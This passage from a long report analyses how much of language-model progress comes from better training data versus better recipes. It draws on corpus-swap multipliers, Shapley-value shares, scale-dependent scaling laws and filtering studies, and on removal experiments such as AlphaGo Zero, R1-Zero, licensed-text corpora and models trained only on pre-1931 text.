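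Because the budgets are small, the experiment compares the quality of corpora at a given number of tokens and leaves out the advantage of having more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that many, so the runs would rarely have needed to repeat text. At ten times the budget, a model would need about 18 billion tokens, or two passes through OpenWebText, and the newer corpora would also benefit from being larger.

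Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and Patel and Han did not investigate new sources, expert-written material or synthetic text. The factor of 12 therefore measures the gain on these tests from better selection and extraction, not how much people contributed by writing more.

### The Pile and NeoX

Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary records, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han point out that its designers aimed for variety, and that what a model learns from patents may not help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scale because it is much bigger. If the experiment had stopped at the Pile, its results would have suggested that newer data made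 models worse.

The other exception is NeoX, an open recipe from after GPT-3. It did better than GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets and worse at the largest. NeoX had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, so the reversal may be noise in OLMES. Patel and Han had to extrapolate a curve to get a multiplier for both the Pile and NeoX, which adds error. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe was also unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

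Recipes are harder to compare fairly than corpora because poor settings can make a recipe look worse than it is. Patel and Han searched for the best learning rate at five combinations of model size and tokens per parameter, then fitted a formula to set it for other combinations. For OLMo-2 they used the values Ai2 recommends for models of this size. They warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe multipliers, because the bars reflect differences between seeds but not the limits of their tuning. Allen-Zhu's results suggest the same concern, since tuning alone seemed to bring more than twice the gain of the new architecture.

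### Turning multipliers into shares

Patel and Han summarize the result as 3.24 times more efficiency gain from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. This ratio is a poor summary because it depends on the length of the period. If each kept improving at its current yearly rate for another six years, the multipliers would be 144 and about 13.7, and the ratio would grow to 10.5 even though the balance between data and recipes had not changed. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of the data multiplier is 66% of the sum of the two logarithms over either six or twelve years.

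Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus directly with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus. They found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Even the 66% figure assumes that the two separate gains multiply, which would give about 44 times. The gains from changing the corpus and changing the recipe overlap, so the share of each depends on which changes first. The shares in the next table are calculated from Patel and Han's multipliers, not reported by them, and assume that both single gains start from the 2019 corpus and recipe.

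| Order of change | Multiplier from data | Multiplier from recipe | Data's share | Recipe's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% | 8% |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% | 48% |
| Shapley value | | | 72% | 28% |

In the first row, the corpus raises the multiplier to 12.0, and the recipe supplies the remaining 15/12.0 = 1.25. In the second, the recipe raises it to 3.7, and the corpus supplies the remaining 15/3.7 = 4.1. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of 15.

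It is uncertain whether the single gains start from the 2019 pair, because Patel and Han don't state which recipe they kept while changing the corpus, or which corpus they kept while changing the recipe. If they kept the 2025 ones, the first two rows swap. Data's share is then 92% when it changes last and 52% when it changes first, and the average is still 72%. A mixture of baselines fits the numbers less well. If the corpus gain was measured with the 2019 recipe and the recipe gain with the 2025 corpus, the two would be successive steps from the old pair to the new one. At a fixed score, their product would then have to be 15, but it is three times that.

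The error bars change the shares less than the order in which data and recipe are swapped. If the data gain is one standard deviation lower and the recipe gain one higher, the Shapley value for data falls to 63%, and in the opposite case it rises to 81%. The error bars also don't explain the overlap between the two gains, because over six years even the low ends of the separate gains multiply to about 26, which is more than the high end of the joint gain, about 20.

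The overlap may be partly due to the small scale of the comparison. The 2025 pair matches the 2019 pair with about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, a very small run, and Patel and Han expect many recipe improvements to do little at small scale. Better text may also remove some of the difficulties that a better recipe would otherwise overcome.

### Additive scores and overlapping multipliers

All this seems to conflict with another of their findings. Patel and Han fitted the OLMES scores in their grid of 49 combinations with a formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the corpus:

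score = average + recipe effect + data effect

It accounted for 88% of the variation, leaving about 12% for interaction and noise. They concluded that the gains are mostly independent and that a developer does not need a particular corpus to benefit from a particular recipe.

But an additive formula can fit well even when interaction matters a great deal. The same kind of formula explains 89% of the variation in the four SAT solver averages, although half of the total gain appeared only when both the solver and the computer were new. It explains 94% of the variation in the logarithms of 1, 12.0, 3.7 and 15, although the joint gain is a third of what independence would predict. The fit measures how much of the variation across the whole table comes from the rows and columns separately, but the interaction that matters for dividing progress is concentrated in the one cell that combines the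 newest recipe with the newest corpus.

Scores and multipliers can also behave differently because they measure different gaps between the curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old corpus and recipe score 30 at the largest budget. The new corpus adds 12 points, the new recipe adds 6, and both together add 18, so the score effects are additive. A multiplier measures how far compute can fall before the newer model's score drops back to 30, which depends on the slope of its curve.

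If each tenfold cut in compute costs the new corpus with the old recipe 11.1 points, the new recipe with the old corpus 10.6, and the new pair 15.3, the first two have multipliers of 12 and 3.7. The new pair's multiplier is only 15 because its curve is steeper. Data then contributes two thirds of the points whichever is swapped first, but from 52% to 92% of the saving in compute, depending on the order. The published averages are consistent with these slopes but aren't enough to confirm them.

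### The choice of recipes

These shares also depend on how good the recipe available to represent each year was. Patel and Han's figure of 1.24 times a year is well below the 1.6 to 1.7 that METR cites for GPT-2-sized models. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the second to about 17 to 24.

If recipes had improved by 17 to 24 times in the crossed experiment, data's share of the summed logarithms would have been about 45% instead of 66%. This is only an illustration, because it mixes two different tests. Speedrun contributors have spent almost two years optimizing one small model to reach a target loss on one corpus. Patel and Han used published recipes, most of which were developed for much larger models, and a single team could do only limited tuning.

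Patel and Han used one corpus per year, and they say other choices could have given quite different multipliers. If a group spent as long fitting a corpus to OLMES as speedrunners have spent fitting recipes to FineWeb, it would very likely find a multiplier above 12.

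## Why does the answer change with model size and with the test?

Patel and Han's 72% share for data comes from training runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and a single set of fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs in industry have probably used more than ten million times as much compute. The share would hold for the biggest models only if the multipliers for data and recipes stayed constant as compute grew, and the multiplier for the best-known recipe change doesn't.

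### Multipliers that grow with compute

An improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same proportion of compute at every budget, and scale-dependent if the proportion changes. Suppose the loss above the irreducible level falls as P/C^a with the old method and as Q/C^b with the new one, where C is compute. Working out the budgets at which the two losses match gives

multiplier = (P/Q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

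If a and b are equal, C cancels and the multiplier is constant. If b is larger, the new curve is steeper, and the multiplier grows as developers add compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured this for the switch from LSTMs to transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised). They trained both designs on C4, a filtered web corpus, at sizes up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With their fitted constants, the formula gives a multiplier of about 7 at 10^16 FLOP, 49 at 10^19 and 340 at 10^22, although the transformer is the same at all three budgets.

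Fitting a yearly trend while compute budgets are growing would therefore make a single invention look like steady algorithmic progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, shows the size of this effect using an earlier version of the results. The estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold along the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

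### A gap of 6.5 times

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers revert one component and measure the drop in performance. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Multiplier |
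|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each layer's computation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | Below 1.05 |

The measured gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. When the researchers reverted four components of the transformer at once, they expected a loss of 3.55 times and found 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Reverting one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because comparing individual runs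 instead of fitted curves raises the 1.33 to 2.7.

Small experiments alone leave most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 to the adoption of Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens, and 2.6 to everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

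Better data might fill part of that gap, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They took a factor of at most 3 from the literature, mainly because most older web corpora in the DataComp-LM comparison were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. They left it out of their total because they judged it too uncertain. They also left out a factor of 1.68 for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, the two would account for at most about 5 of the 6.5.

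That near match deserves little weight. The largest runs took around 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation extends roughly 100,000 times beyond them. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The low total leaves a 45-fold gap, and the high total leaves none. Forethought also cites two studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 7 and 20 times, instead of the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used. A factor of 7 would by itself cut the gap to less than 2-fold.

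Even the changes they call scale-invariant may not have a quite constant multiplier. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the version with older components. By the formula, this small difference doubles the multiplier over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

### Measuring against an LSTM or a transformer

When the benefit of an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and change nothing else. The multiplier for these models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Relative to a dense transformer, in which the whole network processes every token, the multiplier is always 2, so a growth rate of 0% is also correct.

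Data's share also depends on the reference model. Suppose better data accounted for the entire 6.5-fold gap. On a logarithmic scale, data would then account for 19% of the 22,000-fold gain over the LSTM but 45% of the gain of about 63-fold over an early transformer, even though the corpora would have improved by the same amount in both cases. This partly explains why Patel and Han, who started with GPT-2, could find a much larger share for data than the reconstruction seems to allow.

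The answer also changes with the reference corpus. In the study with Apple researchers, the multiplier for the selected web documents was more than twice as large relative to unfiltered text as it was relative to a good filtered corpus. A developer who already filters well should expect the smaller gain.

### What better text does to the curve

Accounts of data quality often assume that one good token is worth a fixed number of ordinary ones. Subramanyam and Chen, for example, add a single quality parameter to the Chinchilla law. Under this assumption, quality would shift the curve without changing its slope. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built 23 corpora, called QualityPajama, from the same web archive. Fourteen were filtered, for example to remove offensive pages or duplicates,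 and nine contained pages that a language model had rewritten. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, each in a single pass over its text, and fitted the Chinchilla law separately to each corpus.

Every constant in the law changed with the corpus, including the exponents. A larger exponent usually came with a larger coefficient, and the two have opposite effects on loss. For example, removing exact duplicates from one filtered corpus lowered the data coefficient B from 442 to 157, which reduces loss, and the exponent β from 0.171 to 0.156, which makes loss fall more slowly as data is added. At a trillion tokens, deduplication lowers the data penalty B/D^β from 3.9 to 2.1. The smaller exponent would outweigh the smaller coefficient only beyond about 10^30 tokens, far more text than exists.

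For other pairs of corpora, the fitted loss curves crossed at sizes developers could reach, so the corpus that was better at a small budget was worse at a large one. At about the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best number of tokens per parameter also differed between corpora by a factor of up to 182. Swapping corpora while keeping the same ratio of tokens to parameters may therefore make a good corpus look bad.

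The extrapolations are less reliable than the experiments. The fitted irreducible loss for the filtered corpora was often between 0.05 and 0.5, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and ordinary English is surely less predictable than such low values imply. The estimate that removing exact duplicates cuts compute by a factor of 100 while keeping 83% of the text relies on such fits and could be badly wrong.

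Even if data quality changes the exponents, a steeper curve is not enough to identify better data, because a change of architecture can also steepen it. Ardalani and colleagues say earlier studies found that architecture mainly affects the coefficients, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent by more than a third.

### How much text to throw away

Patel and Han mostly measured improvements from filtering, which should depend on scale because a strict filter leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this with models that match images to captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept the best 10%. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered pairs were 7.5 points more accurate than models trained on the full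 pool. Beyond 450 million samples, models trained on the full pool were more accurate.

Even when language models see each text only once, the best filter can become looser with scale. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, it kept 3% of the documents at 10^20 FLOP and 30% at 10^23. The researchers suggest that small models need more selective text, while larger ones can learn from noisier and more varied documents. The best filter loosened much more gradually when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, so model size seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

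Another team ran similar experiments with a classifier that ranks documents by quality, reported in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), but found no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise. They suspect the other result depends on extrapolation. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) also found that strict filtering can still help when the filtered data is repeated. With suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered corpus could beat one pass over the ten-times-larger corpus it came from, at compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude.

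*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports the most extreme test. The researchers applied five filters to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, each keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, for as many passes as helped. At low compute, the unfiltered version gave the highest average loss of the six on three collections of text. At high compute it gave the lowest, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. With a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered version never seemed likely to catch up.

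This result is about getting the most from a fixed pool of text, and the compute required rises steeply with the size of the pool. Unfiltered text began to give the billion-parameter model better results after about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For the full 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13%, at about 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest pre-training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1/2,000 as much. Even if the projection is right, filtering is still the better choice for developers today.

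### From small models to large ones

Patel and Han expect their own data result to weaken with scale. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its training data carefully, whereas a large model has enough spare capacity to learn what is useful from a lot of poor text. They add that developers may train their largest models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla law recommends, to make them cheaper to run. At those token counts, training on strictly filtered data would take dozens of passes over it, well beyond the ten that Fang and colleagues tested.

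They also think recipes matter more at scale, in a way that multipliers don't capture. Much research on architectures and training aimed to stop large runs from failing, for example when gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) grow out of control. If the old recipe fails above some size, no amount of extra compute lets it match the new one, so there is no multiplier to measure.

There are also reasons to think the gain from data grows with model size. Newer corpora are much larger, so big training runs can use new text where an older corpus would force repetition. Better data might also make error fall faster as training scales up. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work that ties the exponents in scaling laws to properties of the data, and an earlier study in which careful pruning made error fall faster than the usual power law. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining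 Data Composition* (2026) describes an example from particle physics, in which models learn from records of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Pre-training on ordinary jets barely changed the best split of compute between data and model size. Adding simulated jets from hypothetical heavy particles changed it sharply and lowered the loss most for the largest models.

Small changes in slope can change data's measured share substantially. The next table starts from Patel and Han's multipliers of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes, holds the recipe multiplier constant, and extrapolates from 10^19 to 10^26 FLOP. It assumes power-law curves and leaves out the overlap between the two gains, so data's starting share is 66%.

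| Effect of newer corpora on the slope | Data multiplier at 10^26 FLOP | Data's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% steeper | 52 | 75% |
| No change | 12 | 66% |
| 10% shallower | 2 | 35% |

If the recipe multiplier doubled over the same range, as the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would imply, the middle row would fall to 55%. The filtering studies make the bottom row more plausible than the top one for gains from stricter selection. There is no comparable evidence in either direction for data from new sources.

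### One corpus, different tests

Mohri and colleagues found that scrambled text can improve a model on one test and not on another. To the 670-million-token pool, they added twice as many tokens of documents with their words in random order. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better on ordinary text than one trained on the pool alone, probably because even scrambled documents show which words occur together. But the advantage disappeared when they scored only the first token of each document. After several words, the context shows whether a document is scrambled, but the first token has no earlier words before it, so the model's prediction must allow for both kinds of document.

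The first token hardly matters in practice, but the same thing happens with tests that matter. Niklaus and colleagues' question-and-answer tables raised the score on reading comprehension but lowered it on HellaSwag. Suppose the new recipe had a multiplier of 3.7 on both tests. If the tables had a multiplier of 12 on reading comprehension, data's share there would be 66%. If the tables doubled the compute needed to reach a given HellaSwag score, their multiplier there would be 0.5 and data's share would be negative.

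The corpora that give the lowest loss on web text are often different from those that do well on multiple-choice questions. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding that quality classifiers may improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text that people consider high quality. Ardalani and colleagues scored their models on held-out web pages and 16 other kinds of text, and ranked the filters by each fitted constant. The rankings agreed only moderately from one kind of text to another, with an average rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A comparison of filters on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of how they compare on another. For the corpora with rewritten text, the correlation was mostly above 0.75.

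Most of the evidence for a small data share uses loss on general text, while the 72% comes from multiple-choice questions, so the choice of test may explain part of the gap. The two kinds of study also cover different periods and budgets, and nobody has tested the same models both ways to separate these explanations.

Patel and Han say benchmarks for coding or problem solving would probably reward very different data work and produce very different multipliers. Their newest corpus was filtered from web pages, which contain little code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when models train on such pages, their loss on code levels off above what training on code would reach. If the target loss is below that level, models trained on the web corpus can't reach it with any budget, so a corpus with enough code has no finite multiplier. An investigator would then have to credit data with all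 of the improvement, even though the new text might be only an existing archive of public code.

The size of the experiment also limits which tests are useful. At 20 tokens per parameter, even Patel and Han's largest budget is enough only for a model of roughly 300 million parameters, which is probably too small to do well on difficult programming tasks. These tasks are closer to what developers now sell, but measuring data's share of progress on them would take much larger runs.

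## What happens when human data are removed?

A corpus swap compares one collection of human writing with another, so even a reliable estimate of data's share of AI progress would not show how much that progress depends on people. A more direct test is to remove something people supplied, retrain, and measure how much performance drops. Researchers have done this with records of Go games, worked solutions to mathematics problems, web pages whose owners block AI crawlers, and nearly everything written after 1930. Each experiment removed one human input and kept others, and the size of the drop depended heavily on what replaced that input.

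### Go, chess and shogi

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its networks first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against themselves. DeepMind (2017) skipped the first stage when it trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from its own games. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

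That match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search procedure that looks ahead during play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, includes a closer comparison, in which the same kind of network was trained on expert games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, and at first it also played better, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games. Its program, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program in each.

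The method still depends entirely on the rules of these games, which people wrote. The rules let a computer generate as many new positions as needed, and they determine who won each game. The network learns from that result as its reward. DeepMind could therefore replace human game records with compute. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips over 24 hours just to generate games.

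In Go, even random play also produces a winner, so the network can learn from its first game. A network that writes random text would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so it would almost never receive a reward. This is probably the main reason nobody has repeated the AlphaGo Zero result for language from a random start.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried removing a smaller part of the human data. Developers usually begin post-training by having the model imitate written examples of good answers. For a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16% to 71%.

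R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained its main model, R1, on a small set of long, readable solutions before the reinforcement learning. R1 reached about 80%, roughly nine points more than R1-Zero. That difference doesn't measure the value of human demonstrations, because DeepSeek also gave R1 further rounds of training, and language models had drafted many of the readable solutions before people cleaned them up.

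R1-Zero also kept most of its human input. People had written the practice problems and the answers used to check its solutions. The base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it human writing that would have included textbooks and worked solutions. Without that training, it could not have solved 16% of the contest problems before reinforcement learning began.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human-written problems as well. The model invents three kinds of task about short programs, in which it must predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. A computer runs every proposed program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output each time. The system stores valid tasks, and the model sees some of them as examples when it invents new ones.

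The paper's subtitle describes this as reasoning with "zero data", but the algorithm starts with a pretrained language model. The researchers also chose the three kinds of task and the programming language. Like the rules of Go, the program that runs the code can check as many tasks as the available compute allows. The experiment removes human problems and solutions only from the last stage of training, so it provides little evidence about how the model would do without human text in the earlier stages.

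### Corpora limited by permission

Most human writing enters a model during pre-training. Removing all of it is hard even to define, because synthetic text comes from models trained on human writing. Researchers have instead removed text whose owners haven't agreed to share it.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, Wikipedia, computer code, patents, court decisions and old books. After filtering, they weighted the sources mainly by how well small models did when trained on each one alone. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text but only 4% of the final mixture. They then trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from either this mixture or one of several other corpora, using about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP per model.

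The table gives some of the scores. Random guessing would score about 25 on MMLU and HellaSwag and 50 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The average also includes four tests not shown.

| Corpus | Openly licensed only | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web pages) | No | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
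| Common Pile mixture | Yes | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | No | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |

A model trained only on licensed text scored 2.9 points lower than one trained on FineWeb, mostly because of lower scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the licensed sources contain few personal blogs, tutorials and hobby pages, which matter for HellaSwag. The licensed-text model did no worse on MMLU, but both models scored so close to chance that this is weak evidence.

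The measured loss also depends on how good the licensed corpus is. With Common Corpus, an earlier collection of about the same size but with much less English text, the loss would have been 6.1 points, more than twice as large. Both comparisons exclude the same web pages, so the difference comes from which permitted text researchers found and how well they filtered and mixed it. A removal experiment therefore partly measures the work that went into the replacement.

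At a larger scale, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, while five models of the same size and token count, trained on unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5. The higher average is less impressive than it looks because the other models came out in 2023 and had their own training recipes, and much of the new model's advantage came from two programming tests. On HellaSwag it scored 62.6, while the others scored at least 70.3.

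Licensed text may also run short. The filtered corpus holds about 460 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token, as Kandpal and colleagues did. They cite Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3 on the same tests. Matching that count would take nearly 80 passes over the licensed corpus, and the experiments on repetition suggest that most of those passes would add very little. Removing unlicensed text would therefore probably hurt performance more at modern training scales than it did in these experiments.

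Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, studied a milder restriction. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and many began blocking AI companies in 2023. The researchers took FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. For a second version, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

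The unrestricted model averaged 42.5 on ten tests, the model without the blocked sites 42.8, and the model that also lacked the news publishers 42.6. The restricted models didn't really do better, because their lead comes from Winogrande, a two-choice test where guessing gives 50 and the three models scored 52.2, 57.5 and 55.2. On the other nine tests, the first restricted model averaged 0.3 points less than the unrestricted one, which could easily be noise.

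Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect to other pages substituting for the removed ones. Other sites republish news stories, so removing a publisher's own pages leaves many copies. The proportion of documents that shared a run of 50 tokens (words or word pieces) with the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. All the models also processed the same number of tokens, so other educational pages replaced the removed ones.

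Some material was harder to replace. The restricted models did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of blocked medical sites by taking a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and giving it 100 billion more. It scored 63.0 on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research, when the new tokens included pages from those sites, and 61.4 when they didn't. In a similar test on a model first trained on only 90 billion tokens, the medical pages brought no gain on PubMedQA, so specialist text may matter more once a model has learned the basics.

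### Text from before 1931

The licensed and crawl-permitted corpora still contain a great deal of modern writing. Several projects in 2026 removed nearly all of it by training "vintage" models on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and compute, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

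The vintage model did worse on average, mostly on tests of knowledge. Some of those questions were about things nobody knew in 1930, and leaving them out roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. So at the same compute, 95 years of later writing, including the web, added little to these basic abilities.

The result was the opposite in programming. Levine and colleagues gave both kinds of model a set of Python problems, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly with scale. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

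Part of the gap between the twins comes from the many errors computers made when transcribing the old documents from scans, not from when people wrote the text. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, for the same compute, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better transcription would therefore narrow the gap without any new writing.

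Other errors probably make the gap look too small. Some later text got past the filters, so the vintage model knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. For the chat version, Levine and colleagues used two of Anthropic's Claude models, one to judge answers and another as a conversation partner, so modern human writing influenced that version indirectly. The comparison with the twin, however, uses the base model.

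Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of post-training too. The answers in their training examples come from historical documents, and each answer may use only words from its source passage, apart from common function words. But Claude wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The table compares its scores with those of other base models. Guessing would give about 25 on each test.

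| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

This comparison is much weaker evidence of the value of modern text than the comparison between talkie and its twin, because the models differ in size, compute, recipe and number of tokens as well as in the date of their training text. The difference between the two vintage models is as large as many of the differences between old and modern ones, and 17 more years of writing can't plausibly explain it. Talkie had almost five times as much text and used more than three times as much compute.

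An existing modern model is rarely a good control for a historical one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), an October paper on Polish models trained only on text from before 1918, compares them with two modern models. The stronger one, Bielik, began as a version of Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5, so it has learned from far more than Polish text. The other, papuGaPT2, was trained only on Polish and has 124 million parameters, close to the 107 million of one of the historical models. Their similar size rules out model size as an explanation for a difference between those two, but the training recipe and the amount of text remain uncontrolled.

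Removing modern text can improve results on tests about the past. *Chronologic*, a benchmark published in September 2026, measures how well models represent earlier periods. When it scored models by the probability they gave to each possible answer, the talkie base model came first in every category. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than guessing because they gave low probability to the older style of the authentic answers. Modern text therefore lowers scores on this test, though it greatly raises them on Python problems.

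### Inputs that can replace each other

These losses can be very different from what each input contributed to progress, because a removal experiment measures what a model would lose today if one input disappeared and everything else stayed available. News sites, for example, may have contributed even if removing them caused no loss.

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of current affairs when its training data contain neither newspaper sites nor the sites that copy their stories. It scores 60 with only one of these sources and 62 with both. Removing either source from the full data lowers the score by only 2 points, because the other remains. The two losses add up to 4 points, but the sources together raised the score by 22, so treating each loss as that source's contribution would explain only 18% of the gain.

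The Shapley value gives each source 11 points, the average of the 20 it adds when it comes first and the 2 it adds when it comes second. This still understates what journalists contributed, because the copies would not exist without the original stories. If newspapers had never existed, the model would lose all 22 points. Fan and colleagues removed news sites from a corpus, which is a much smaller change than if journalism had never existed.

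AlphaGo Zero shows that the value of human data can also change over time. By late 2017 DeepMind could train a Go program without human games and without losing strength. In 2016 it had no program that strong that had learned only from self-play, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had started from human games. Those games should therefore get some credit for the progress made by 2016, even though self-play later replaced them. Human demonstrations will likewise deserve some credit for earlier progress in language models if self-play someday replaces them.

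### Inputs that need each other

Removal can also exaggerate an input's contribution. R1-Zero scored about 16% on the AIME contest before reinforcement learning and 71% after it, so removing reinforcement learning loses 55 points, or 77% of the final score. Without pre-training, the network would start from random weights and almost certainly solve none of the problems, so the loss would be all 71 points, or 100%. The two losses add up to 177% of the final score.

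Both percentages correctly measure how much the model would lose, but they can't both be shares of the total because they add up to more than 100%. Shapley values, which average what each stage adds over both possible orders, do add up to 100%. Pre-training adds 16 points if it comes first and 71 if it comes second, for an average of 43.5, or 61% of the total. Reinforcement learning adds 55 points after pre-training and none before it, for an average of 27.5, or 39%.

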